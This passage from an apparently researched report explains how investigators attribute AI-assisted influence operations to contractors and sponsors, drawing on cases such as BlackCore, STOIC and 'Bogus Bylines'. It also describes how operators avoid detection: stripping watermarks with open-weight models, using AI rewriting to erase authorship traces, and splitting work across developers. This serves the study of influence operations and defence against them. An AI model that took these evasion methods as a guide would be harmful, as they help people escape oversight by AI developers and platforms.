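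Classifiers can do well in controlled conditions. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their classifier correctly identified which of four commercial models had written 85.9% of unaltered summaries. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.978 for political texts, though on only 24 held-out statements. But Yuan and colleagues also found that deliberate rewriting could make classifiers attribute text to a wrong model of the rewriter's choice 60.8% of the time, on average. An operator could therefore plant a misleading fingerprint. Even an authentic fingerprint of a Chinese open-weight model would be poor evidence of a Chinese operator, because anyone can download the model.

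### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the division changes with every word. The model picks green words more often. A person who doesn't know the key will use about as many green words as red ones, so a 200-word passage should contain around 100 green words. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10 million passages.

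An investigator can make that count only with the key, which developers normally keep to themselves. An outside researcher must therefore either ask the developer to check the text or use a detector the developer provides. A positive result identifies the model but not the customer, unless the developer gives each account its own pattern or can find the text in its records.

Provenance labels are signed records, attached to a picture or document, of how it was made. Anyone with suitable software can read them, but they are easy to lose because screenshots and text copied into a social media post don't carry them.

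Someone running an open-weight model can leave out both the watermark and the label because they control the software that selects each word and saves the file. For this reason, Icard and colleagues consider watermarks unsuitable for cases like CopyCop, where the operators don't want to cooperate. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a human wrote the text.

### Characters that stay in character

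Operators often want an account to sound like the same person for months. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models running on ordinary computers could do this. He gave four models descriptions of eight characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one, and had them reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one round the models answered the original post, and in another they answered the comment that had persuaded its author. They produced 11,520 replies, with no refusals.

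Another language model scored how well each reply fitted its character on a scale of 1 to 5, and the median was between 4.1 and 4.3. Scores differed little between models and much more between characters. Arguing also made the characters more extreme. Among those on the far left and far right, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post counted as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 85% of replies to a counter-argument.

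An account's voice may reveal more about the character description an operator gives the model than about the model itself. If a team switched models but kept its descriptions, its accounts might still sound alike. Investigators could use that resemblance to connect the accounts, but it wouldn't identify who wrote the descriptions.

Olejnik suggests that this steadiness could expose such accounts. Real people get tired, change the subject and sometimes concede a point, so an account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric in every argument deserves a closer look. He recommends following accounts through whole conversations and testing suspected ones with reworded versions of the same question.

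The idea is plausible, but Olejnik did not test it as a detector. The study included no human accounts, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and committed activists can also be very consistent. A character's ideological scores typically varied by about 6% of their average, but those of a calm, analytical far-right character varied by 23%. All the replies were short and in English, and one of the four models that wrote them also scored them.

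### The "Svetofor coalition"

The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian in their social media posts, but the "Svetofor coalition" slip appeared in a website article that ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI thinks someone drafted the article in a Slavic language and then machine-translated it.

A similar lapse occurred on Telegram. One of the operators had ChatGPT make profile pictures for a dozen channels, including "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet. The channel's description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operator repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian, which is better evidence of the operator's working language than the odd English.

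The word *svetofor* alone would not have shown that the operators were in Russia. The institute claimed to be in Israel, which has a large Russian-speaking population, and a genuine institute there with Russian-speaking staff could have made the same mistake. The case for operators in Russia rests mainly on OpenAI's judgment that the ChatGPT accounts very likely originated there, but OpenAI published no login data for them.

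OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American research body, but the website credited it to an Australian food scientist whose name resembles that of one of the real authors. An analysis of the site's writing style would mostly have described academics who had nothing to do with the operation, so investigators need to remove copied text before they look for an author.

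The text also could not reveal the role of the real people in Israel, which OpenAI left open. They may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, whether as partners, employees or people who believed in it.

### What AI rewriting removes

Several experiments in 2026 measured how much of a writer's identity survives when AI rewrites the text. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) used 450 English essays by learners, 50 for each of nine first languages. The researchers hid names, places and foreign words, then asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's first language. Correcting only outright errors lowered its accuracy slightly, from 88.9% to about 85%. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar freely, and to 28.7% after a full paraphrase.

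Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tried to identify individual writers. They trained attribution programs on old blog posts, work emails and news reports, then tested the programs on other texts by the same people, both in their original form and as rewritten by a small language model. *ECHO* (2026) describes an attempt to link anonymous peer reviews to papers the reviewers had submitted.

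| What the program had to identify | Success by chance | Original text | After heavy AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's first language, out of nine | 11% | 88.9% | 28.7% |
| The blogger, out of 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| The email writer, out of 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| The journalist, out of 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| The reviewer's own paper, within ten guesses | 5.3% | 63.4% | 49.7% |

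Journalists remained recognisable because each covered a fixed subject, which rewriting did not change. *ECHO* measured clues from style and content separately. Heavy rewriting cut the information in style from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information in content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits.

The client in an influence operation usually chooses the subject, so two contractors with the same brief would write about the same things. The clues that survive rewriting may therefore identify the assignment rather than the writer, which makes attribution harder.

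More text makes attribution more accurate, but only up to a point. In a test with 20 bloggers, Malik and Awan could identify every writer from eight original messages. With messages rewritten by an AI assistant, accuracy levelled off near 50% however many they combined, which is still ten times better than chance. However, the real author was always one of the 20 candidates, and an investigator seldom has such a list. Telling the assistant to preserve the writer's voice did little to improve the accuracy of the more sensitive of their two programs.

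The pattern of wrong answers in the native-language test may be more dangerous than the low accuracy. When the paraphrase had removed most clues, GPT-4o often predicted Spanish, and a second classifier, Qwen3.6-Plus, tended to predict Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model defaults to the native language of the learners most common in its training data. An analyst who relied on Qwen could therefore attribute a text to a Chinese speaker when it no longer held any real trace of one.

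Some traces of a writer's language background partly survive AI rewriting. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two classifiers to sort scientific abstracts into eight groups by the writers' language or variety of English. After AI rewriting of abstracts from before 2016, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.73 to between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the AI model, and the other's fell from 0.72 to between 0.53 and 0.57.

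Chinese authors were the easiest to recognise. After GPT-4o rewrote the older abstracts, the first classifier identified only 53% of those by Chinese authors, down from 92%, but it was right about 92% of the abstracts it attributed to them. The researchers inferred authors' languages from names and workplaces, so they may have got some wrong. The clues faded most between the period before 2016 and the years 2016 to 2022, when machine translation improved but ChatGPT was not yet in wide use.

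Neither native-language study included Russian speakers, and both used ordinary editing prompts. The Burke Institute operators explicitly asked ChatGPT to remove the signs of Russian, which may work even better than ordinary editing.

### From anonymous accounts to people

AI can also help investigators by searching for the person behind an account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then had an AI agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

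In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They used one model to summarise each person's posts, a numerical comparison to find the 100 most similar accounts, and two further models to choose and check a match. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method based on lists of attributes.

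Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were fairly easy targets, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews, and the researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly.

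The method relies mainly on what people reveal about their jobs, cities and interests. A paid operator posing as a retired nurse in Ohio gives false details, so the search may find nobody, or find a real nurse who has done nothing wrong. The method should work better on operators' personal accounts, or on several inauthentic accounts that share an invented biography.

AI developers have a better sample of operators' own writing, because prompts are often hurried and in the operator's first language. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer could recognise a known user from prompts alone, without an IP address or account name, by comparing each user's later conversations with earlier ones. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a group of about 30 programmers, but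 for at most about 10% of users in groups of 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference.

A developer might use such a comparison to look for banned operators who have returned under new names. But Pham and colleagues got these results at a setting that also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who were not in the files. At that rate, a developer that screened 10,000 unrelated newcomers could wrongly connect as many as 1,000 of them to someone it already knew.

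## How do investigators get from a hired firm to its client?

Suppose the investigator in Sudland has traced the two hundred accounts to the marketing firm in Norland's capital. The energy ministry still does not appear in the technical evidence. Its officials never logged into an account, registered a domain or wrote a prompt, so no platform, hosting company or AI developer has a record of them. They signed a contract, approved a plan and paid an invoice. The ministry, the firm and a bank hold the records of that, and a few people could choose to talk about it.

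The content of the posts can shorten the list of possible clients. If the firm has thirty clients, perhaps three would gain from stopping the gas terminal: the ministry, a private gas exporter and a company planning a rival terminal. But all three would order much the same posts. The firm might even have written the posts without an order, as samples for a client it hoped to win.

The content of posts is an even less reliable guide to the client when the same operators change sides. Politology, a Russian influence network, first supported Madagascar's President Andry Rajoelina and later tried to isolate him, according to leaked documents described in Forbidden Stories' *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs*. An investigator who had only the posts might have attributed the first campaign to Rajoelina's party and the second to his opponents.

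### Who paid STOIC?

OpenAI and Meta named STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, at the end of May 2024. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group, banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Neither company named a client. The subjects of the posts were little help in identifying one, because OpenAI had found comments about the war in Gaza, an Israeli trade union federation and the Indian election, and it is hard to think of one client who would care about all three.

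A week later Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned STOIC's campaign aimed at American lawmakers and allocated about $2 million to it. Her evidence came from four Israeli officials and from documents about the operation. The ministry denied any involvement and said it had no connection with STOIC.

The newspaper therefore used officials on the client's side and budget documents to link the firm to its client, which two technology companies could not do even with full access to their own data. The evidence is fairly strong because the officials and the documents agreed on a specific ministry and a specific sum. But the officials were anonymous, so readers have to trust the newspaper's checks over the ministry's denial. The report also concerned the American campaign and does not show who wanted the comments about India.

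In its June 2025 description of the "High Five" operation, OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, but did not name a client. The users generated short comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English, that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and criticised Vice President Sara Duterte. The comments appeared on TikTok and Facebook.

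The client could have been the president's own camp, which is the obvious guess, or a party ally or wealthy supporter. The five TikTok channels that OpenAI matched to the users' pitch show that the firm was doing what it described. But the pitch suggests that the firm was still trying to persuade somebody, and it does not show that anybody accepted. OpenAI also could not identify the client of the private Chinese firm behind "Data Center Bandwagon" or of an unknown for-hire actor in a case it calls "Bogus Bylines".

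### BlackCore and the French municipal elections

Between 9 and 19 February 2026, ahead of France's municipal elections on 15 and 22 March, someone created four websites aimed at La France insoumise (LFI), a left-wing party with strongly pro-Palestinian positions. VIGINUM named the campaign Rokh Solis and describes it in *Rokh Solis* (2026). Some of the sites and their Facebook pages attacked LFI's candidates in Marseille and Toulouse, partly with accusations of sexual crimes that VIGINUM considers plainly false or misleading. Other Facebook pages attacked the party's candidate in Roubaix.

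The fourth site, lalternative2026.com, posed as a guide for Muslim voters. It listed 108 left-wing candidates, mostly from LFI or backed by it, as sympathetic to demands such as a religious legal system. Facebook pages in the name of a dissolved Islamist group welcomed the guide, and an invented Catholic nationalist movement warned against it. VIGINUM thinks the same operation was behind both, which would mean that the views either one expressed are not a reliable guide to the sponsor.

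VIGINUM has high confidence that the four sites belong together. All four used Cloudflare to hide their server's address, but they ran on WordPress, which can answer a "pingback" request directly from the server, and the replies showed the same address. Images on three of the sites also had the same author's name in their metadata.

The evidence that foreigners were involved is of mixed quality. Some image files on the voter guide had Hebrew characters in their titles, but those could have come from a freelance designer. The Catholic movement's TikTok account was located in Israel, had posted anti-Muslim videos in English until June 2025, and had apparently once been called "Ireland Real News". A French Catholic movement has no obvious reason to run a repurposed Irish news account from Israel.

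Some of the accounts that spread the French material had also reposted ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. These reposts do not show that ELNET ordered or paid for anything, because operators can repost anybody to give an account a plausible history. VIGINUM concluded that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, went further in its summary and placed that actor in Israel.

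### From the French sites to the firm

BlackCore presented itself online as selling influence, security and technology services to governments. The French sites were on a different server from BlackCore's, so VIGINUM had to connect the two through social media accounts. Most of the evidence connecting them involves Angola.

VIGINUM found 39 Facebook accounts that had helped spread the French material and 48 accounts with Portuguese names that promoted Angola's government and ruling party. The two groups overlapped in several small ways. Two accounts from the French group had liked posts by the Angolan group, an account named "Carlos Fernandes" had previously been named "Alex Dupuis", and some comments under Angolan government posts were in French. BlackCore had a web page called "angola-plan" about training it gave the Angolan government in February 2026.

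A second route to the same 48 accounts starts from BlackCore's server:

1. BlackCore's page for proposals shared a server with a site called electric-marinade.com.
2. The mail server for electric-marinade.com also served "Sadaqah Palestine", a supposed charity for Palestinians. VIGINUM found only three domains on that mail server.
3. The charity's website gave a phone number, which led to a TikTok account located in Israel.
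4. A video on that account carried the logo "Politizando Angola".
5. A Facebook page with that name had joined the same Angolan groups as the 48 accounts.

The mail server and the phone number are good links. The last link is weak because anyone interested in Angolan politics might join those groups. If an investigator were 90% sure of each of five independent links, the whole chain would be only about 59% likely. The "angola-plan" page makes the connection between BlackCore and the Angolan accounts considerably more believable than that, but both routes depend on the same step from the Angolan accounts to the French ones. VIGINUM's judgment that BlackCore was "probably" behind the French campaign fits this evidence.

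The other evidence in the case adds little. BlackCore registered its domain on 22 August 2025, the same month that many of the X accounts that later amplified the French campaign changed their usernames. Its sales material claimed a network of 1,600 invented people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It also described joining Facebook groups, as the French accounts had done, but many such firms advertise similar things.

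VIGINUM also found that one customer of Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, had commissioned both the charity's logo and a website for an Israeli company. It found that this website used the same addresses as BlackCore's, but those addresses belong to Wix, a website builder with a huge number of customers, so the match is almost no evidence that the two sites are connected.

### Scotland, New York and Togo

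Accounts that commented on the supposed charity's X posts also commented on posts by John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, and his Scottish National Party. VIGINUM counted at least 256 accounts and 1,400 comments in four bursts between 6 January and 8 May 2026, the day after the Scottish Parliament election. The comments were in English, and VIGINUM believes a language model wrote them.

These accounts mostly commented on lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts. That looks like a network for rent, which the owner could have rented to BlackCore and to other clients at different times. Strong evidence links the charity to BlackCore's server, but the Scottish comments are linked only to the accounts that posted them.

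For New York, VIGINUM found that several of the 39 Facebook accounts had joined American groups in October 2025 and that two had shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor. This is thin evidence for a campaign. For Togo, the evidence includes a post promoting an Israeli hospital there, on the TikTok account that led to "Politizando Angola". Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters that VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said only that the method "appears" to have been used in these places. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* reported the same news with the suspicion stated as fact in the headline, although it attributed the claim to France.

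### What AI did for BlackCore

The operators used AI for pictures, comments and logistics. They made illustrations for two of the French sites with Google's Gemini, and at least one file still had "Gemini_Generated_Image" in its name. Many of the accounts had AI-generated faces. VIGINUM also found a tool for finding Facebook groups on a site that shared BlackCore's server. The tool used a language model to turn a request into keywords, then searched for groups that matched. Another tool apparently generated the details of invented people. The Fiverr customer had also ordered AI-generated videos, seemingly for audiences in Togo or Gabon.

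Google could search its own records for the account used to make the pictures. That would probably lead to the firm or one of its freelancers, but the client would still be unknown.

Using AI also did not get the campaign an audience. One X account had 416 followers, 403 of them created on the same day. Three days after VIGINUM first looked, the account had 13 followers. On 6 March, 21 Facebook accounts posted the same link under a candidate's post within about a minute. VIGINUM rated the whole operation's visibility as very low.

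### Did anyone find BlackCore's client?

At the start of April, VIGINUM described a new method consistent with foreign interference, according to Euronews (2026). On 13 May, Reuters reported (in a story republished by The Jerusalem Post) that French authorities were examining BlackCore's role and that intelligence agencies were looking for whoever had commissioned it. VIGINUM publicly named the firm on 11 June.

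BlackCore called itself "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company". Reuters could not establish who was behind the company or where it was based, and BlackCore did not answer its repeated messages. After the inquiries, BlackCore took down its websites and LinkedIn page, but VIGINUM could still cite many of the pages because somebody had archived them.

Investigators have only partly identified the contractor, BlackCore. It does not seem to be registered as a company in Israel and may be little more than a brand. One of the tools bore the name of Galacticos AI, which VIGINUM thinks may have developed it. From there, VIGINUM traced links through shared addresses, directorships, photographs from a reception and mutual Instagram follows to several other businesses, and to a former head of Israel's national cyber agency whose incubator supports Galacticos AI.

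A label on a piece of software is decent evidence of who made it, but the maker may have sold it to anyone. Photographs and Instagram follows show that people know each other. VIGINUM acknowledged it could not determine the operators' exact role, and it found nothing to identify the client in France. Brillant told reporters that the investigation had not identified "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist".

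BlackCore could have run the French campaign without a client, either to impress future ones or because the people behind it disliked LFI. An Israeli sponsor or a sympathetic private donor seems plausible because LFI and Swinney have both criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza. But a French political rival would also gain from attacks on LFI, and an interest in Gaza doesn't explain the promotion of Angola's ruling party. The targets are too varied to support a guess about a single sponsor, and there are too few of them to infer much about several sponsors.

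Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel for explanations and help finding whoever was behind the campaign. Unlike VIGINUM, Israeli authorities could question the people involved and demand bank records. In the autumn, LFI's lawyers said they would take the interference in Toulouse to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, as franceinfo's *Les avocats de la France insoumise annoncent saisir le Conseil d'État* reported.

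Angola is different because the government appears in the firm's own material. VIGINUM inferred from the "angola-plan" page that BlackCore had dealt directly with the Angolan government. *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (Alberto Fittarelli, John Scott-Railton and Maia Scott, The Citizen Lab, 2026) identified a campaign in which BlackCore trained Angolan government employees and had them launch an influence operation under supervision, so the client's own staff were also operators. This is good evidence that the firm worked with the Angolan state, but it does not by itself show which office signed for the training or how much it paid. It also does not identify the client in the French case, because a firm with one known client may have others.

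### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

Anthropic identified the contractor more firmly in a case from September 2026, labeled GTG-54002, which it traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the sites' stories.

The operators registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from one installation under one customer's account. This is strong evidence of a single operator, much like the visitor counter that linked twelve CopyCop sites. Anthropic did not publish its evidence linking the account to LKM, so outsiders have to take that link on trust.

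The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly targeting the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anyone who saw only the conservative or only the progressive version would have confidently misidentified who was behind it.

Anthropic saw signs of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict within three minutes of each other. Their coverage usually supported the Congolese government, and most of the invented personas that first followed the network's X accounts had some connection to the DRC. Anthropic could not confirm any customer and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

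That caution is justified because only 318 of the articles, under 4% of the total, concerned the DRC. The simultaneous publication is better evidence than the volume that someone paid for the articles, but the buyer could as easily have been a mining company, a lobbyist or a political party as a ministry.

It is also possible that much of the other 96% had no political client. The operators wrote the articles to raise the sites in search rankings, and an advertising agency can sell links and space on sites that rank well. Anthropic describes the network as changing its politics to suit whoever was paying. That is reasonable, especially since an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 had served several clients at once, but it remains an inference because no customer has been confirmed.

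### A contract that may never have existed

In GTG-84005, the Malaysian case, Anthropic could see a prospective client. It linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The company's people had used Claude to build a system covering all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, with census data and millions of voter records. The system managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The company's people also ran a false news site, "Malaysia Pulse", and fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

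The operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account to support him.

These facts do not show that the Malaysian government hired a Turkish firm to help the prime minister. The firm wanted the regulator's money, but that is not evidence of what the regulator wanted. The prime minister's supporters could have ordered the million views, or the firm could have produced them to show his officials what it could do.

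"Malaysia Pulse" republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets with the outlets' names removed. These articles are another false lead, because an analyst who didn't know who owned the site might take them as a sign of a Russian or Chinese sponsor. BBS may have republished them only because it needed free content.

### Leaked papers and sales pitches

Investigators often depend on leaks when nobody involved will talk. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published findings from 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents described a system for tracking online debates, creating fake personas and generating posts tailored to particular readers. GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.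 Goldstein and Benson concluded that the company had already run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, which GoLaxy denied to The New York Times.

To authenticate documents like these, investigators look for details that they can check elsewhere and that a forger would be unlikely to know. They can compare staff names with company records and academic papers, and contracts with procurement notices. File metadata should fit the supposed dates, and the documents should agree on small matters such as job titles and project codes. Investigators can also bring in outside experts, as the journalists with the Politology leak did.

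A large collection of documents used to be more credible because forging hundreds of consistent pages took a long time. Language models have made that much faster. A collection can also be genuine except for one page, so successful checks on 398 pages do not prove that the remaining one is genuine. The source's motive therefore matters, because an angry employee, a competitor and an intelligence service might each add something different.

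A company's reaction can also provide some evidence. After The New York Times contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its government work from its website. Those references confirm that GoLaxy had advertised such work. Their removal doesn't prove that the leaked papers are genuine, since an innocent firm that expected bad publicity might also remove them.

An authentic sales document may still contain false claims. A genuine pitch shows that a company offered a service, and a genuine profile of a congressman shows that somebody collected information about him, but neither shows that a fake account ever wrote to him. To establish that an operation took place, investigators need the accounts and posts, or a record from the client, such as a payment tied to a report of completed work. The Politology papers were more informative than a pitch because they recorded what the network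 spent.

Reporters can sometimes test a firm's claims about what it can do. In 2022 undercover journalists posing as consultants for a client approached an Israeli group that they later called Team Jorge, which claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections. They asked it to demonstrate its software by using a hashtag to spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu popular on social media, had died. The accounts that spread the hashtag gave the journalists a starting point for finding others in the same network and the campaigns they had been used in.

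The demonstration proved that the group had the accounts it advertised, but not the claims about elections. Investigators still needed separate evidence of a client for each campaign. Canada's intelligence service later assessed the journalists' revelations in a secret brief, now public, titled *Team Jorge Offers Covert Cyber-Enabled Influence Activities for Hire* (2023).

### Contracts on the public record

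In the United States, investigators can find some clients in public filings. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or public relations work in the country for a foreign government, party or other foreign client to register with the Justice Department. They must file their contracts and regularly report what they were paid, and the filings are available online.

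In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered for work on behalf of Israel. The $6 million contract called for content aimed largely at young Americans and for websites that would influence the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Another firm, Bridges Partners, filed papers about an Israeli campaign with paid social media influencers and a budget of about $900,000.

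Both firms got their contracts through Havas, a European advertising group. A researcher who traced a website to Clock Tower through its servers would have found only an American company, and that company's invoices would have led only to Havas. Investigators can identify the state at the end of the chain from the filings, without a leak or an anonymous official.

These contracts were disclosed, so they are not in themselves covert influence operations. A filing can still help identify one if the resulting posts hide their origin, because it states the agreed payment and services, which investigators can compare with what appears online. It will not usually list every account or influencer, and the firm may subcontract some of the work.

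The absence of a filing is weak evidence that no foreign client exists. The law covers work done inside the United States and has several exemptions, so a firm that runs its accounts from Tel Aviv, Istanbul or Paris may not have to file. Deliberately failing to register is a crime, but prosecutors must first learn about the client, and they need the same contracts, payments and witnesses as other investigators to do so.

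## How do sponsors hide, and which evidence survives?

A sponsor that hires a contractor keeps its own name out of the technical evidence. The contractor's staff still connect from somewhere, write in some language and report to someone about their work, and many try to hide these details too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups that hid them well enough to get material into genuine news outlets. "Dark Clark" came from Russia and ran the Social Research Center in Latin America. "Bogus Bylines" came from Iran and offered editors articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

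### An American freelancer in West Asia

Both groups connected to ChatGPT through VPNs. The Russians had to, because OpenAI blocks access from Russia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But they wrote their prompts mainly in Russian, and the operators of "Bogus Bylines" wrote theirs mainly in Persian. OpenAI judged that the two groups appeared to be working from Russia and Iran.

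The Iranian group took less care on social media. It presented one of its invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", as an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X listed his account as connected through a "West Asia android app" and Instagram listed his account as based in Iran.

X's label is weak evidence on its own, since an American who writes about the Middle East might well live there. Instagram's label is more specific, and it is less likely to be wrong when the Persian prompts point to the same country. CNA mentions revealing labels for "at least one" of the seven journalists, so the case for placing the others in Iran probably depends on the ChatGPT accounts behind all seven.

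Operators find it hard to hide their location for long because they have to do so every time they connect, and the platform keeps a record of any slip. Someone who logs in 1,000 times and forgets to use the VPN once in every 500 logins on average has about an 86% chance of slipping at least once.

A VPN also can't hide the failure of an operator's own connection. In June 2025, dozens of X accounts that posed as supporters of Scottish independence stopped posting as the war with Israel disrupted power and internet access in Iran, the UK Defence Journal reported. Genuine Scottish campaigners would have had no reason to stop. The gap in posting fits operators in Iran much better than operators elsewhere who rented Iranian servers, though it doesn't show who employed them.

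### Good English, no past

The operators of "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT to remove signs that might have made an editor suspicious. They supplied drafts in English and had the model adapt them to particular publications' requirements, then write the emails pitching them, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the authors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles, mostly on the conflict between the United States and Iran.

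One of these outlets, the UK-based Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC count cited in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, thinks that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write convincingly enough for such outlets. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can register and staff do not review posts in advance, so publication there is much weaker evidence that the writing fooled an editor.

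The model improved the prose but could not give the supposed authors a real past. A working journalist normally has former colleagues, earlier articles and people who have met them. Investigators can look for these however good the English is, as OpenAI did when it searched Norwegian archives for the nonexistent "Dr Manuel Godsin". Finding none suggests that the author is invented but does not identify who invented them.

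"Dark Clark" used AI to imitate both native speakers and institutions. Its operators used ChatGPT to help write forged documents and scripts for fake audio recordings in the official style of the target country. Because AI can help forgers avoid awkward phrasing, polished writing is now weaker evidence that a government letter is genuine. The office named on the letter can still check whether it sent it.

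Language clues survive mainly in prompts and in text that operators produced without the model, such as the phrase "Svetofor coalition" on the Burke Institute's website.

### What the developer no longer sees

"Dark Clark" did most of its work without ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They used the chatbot mainly to write reports for an unidentified superior, so OpenAI learned about much of the operation from those reports, as it had in the "cyber special operations" case.

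Linvill told NPR that the operators, like many office workers, were looking for a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught. They used ChatGPT to write reports that they could have written in an ordinary word processor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the reports provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. If the operators had written them without ChatGPT, some of those campaigns might still look like local scandals.

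Other operators divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. A year later its operators were using ChatGPT again, along with other companies' AI tools for making YouTube videos. In February 2025 OpenAI described two groups, apparently from China, that had used or tried to use both its models and those of another American laboratory. One case involved an apparent surveillance operation and the other anti-American content.

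When an operator switches between models from different developers, each developer sees less of the operation. One company may see a request for a video of a busy street and another a request to translate a caption, and neither request might look suspicious. But the operator then has accounts with two companies, each of which may hold connection and payment records. In October 2025 OpenAI linked an actor it calls "A2Z" to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, which suggests that investigators can sometimes connect work divided between companies.

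Moving to an open-weight model removes more evidence. How much depends on where the operator runs it:

| | Developer's own service, such as ChatGPT | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on the operator's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have the prompts and drafts | The developer and the operator | The operator and possibly the hosting company | The operator |
| Who has connection or payment records for the model | The developer | The hosting company | Possibly nobody, apart from whoever sold the equipment |
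| Who can search for the model's exact wording in public posts | The developer | Anyone who obtains the operator's files | Anyone who obtains the operator's files |

When operators run an open-weight model on a private machine, outsiders can't learn of a plan before it is carried out, as OpenAI did from the request to discredit Sanae Takaichi. They also can't see which requests the model refused, which language the operators worked in or what the operators told their superiors. Investigators may lose their starting point as well. Without the prompts about Takaichi, OpenAI would have had to notice a handful of obscure memes to find the operation.

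The published material and the platforms' records of who posted it survive. A private model can also create new traces, such as CopyCop's chatbot login page and the server somebody had to pay for. These clues are harder to find than a chat history, and investigators need a reason to look for them.

Developers' reports therefore give a distorted picture of who uses AI for influence operations, because they mostly describe operators who chose a service whose owner could watch them. Linvill has questioned whether China would use OpenAI's models at all if it were "really serious" about influencing the debate on data centres, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. He may be overestimating the operators, since the "cyber special operations" user worked with locally run Chinese models and still brought the reports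 to ChatGPT. But more disciplined teams would not appear in developers' reports, so their absence is no evidence that they are rare.

### Fewer accounts to connect

Operators also try to stop investigators from connecting their accounts. The Chinese team behind "Data Center Bandwagon" discussed ways to separate activity so it would not look coordinated. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) draws on the team's own work report, so this attempt to hide coordination left written evidence of the coordination.

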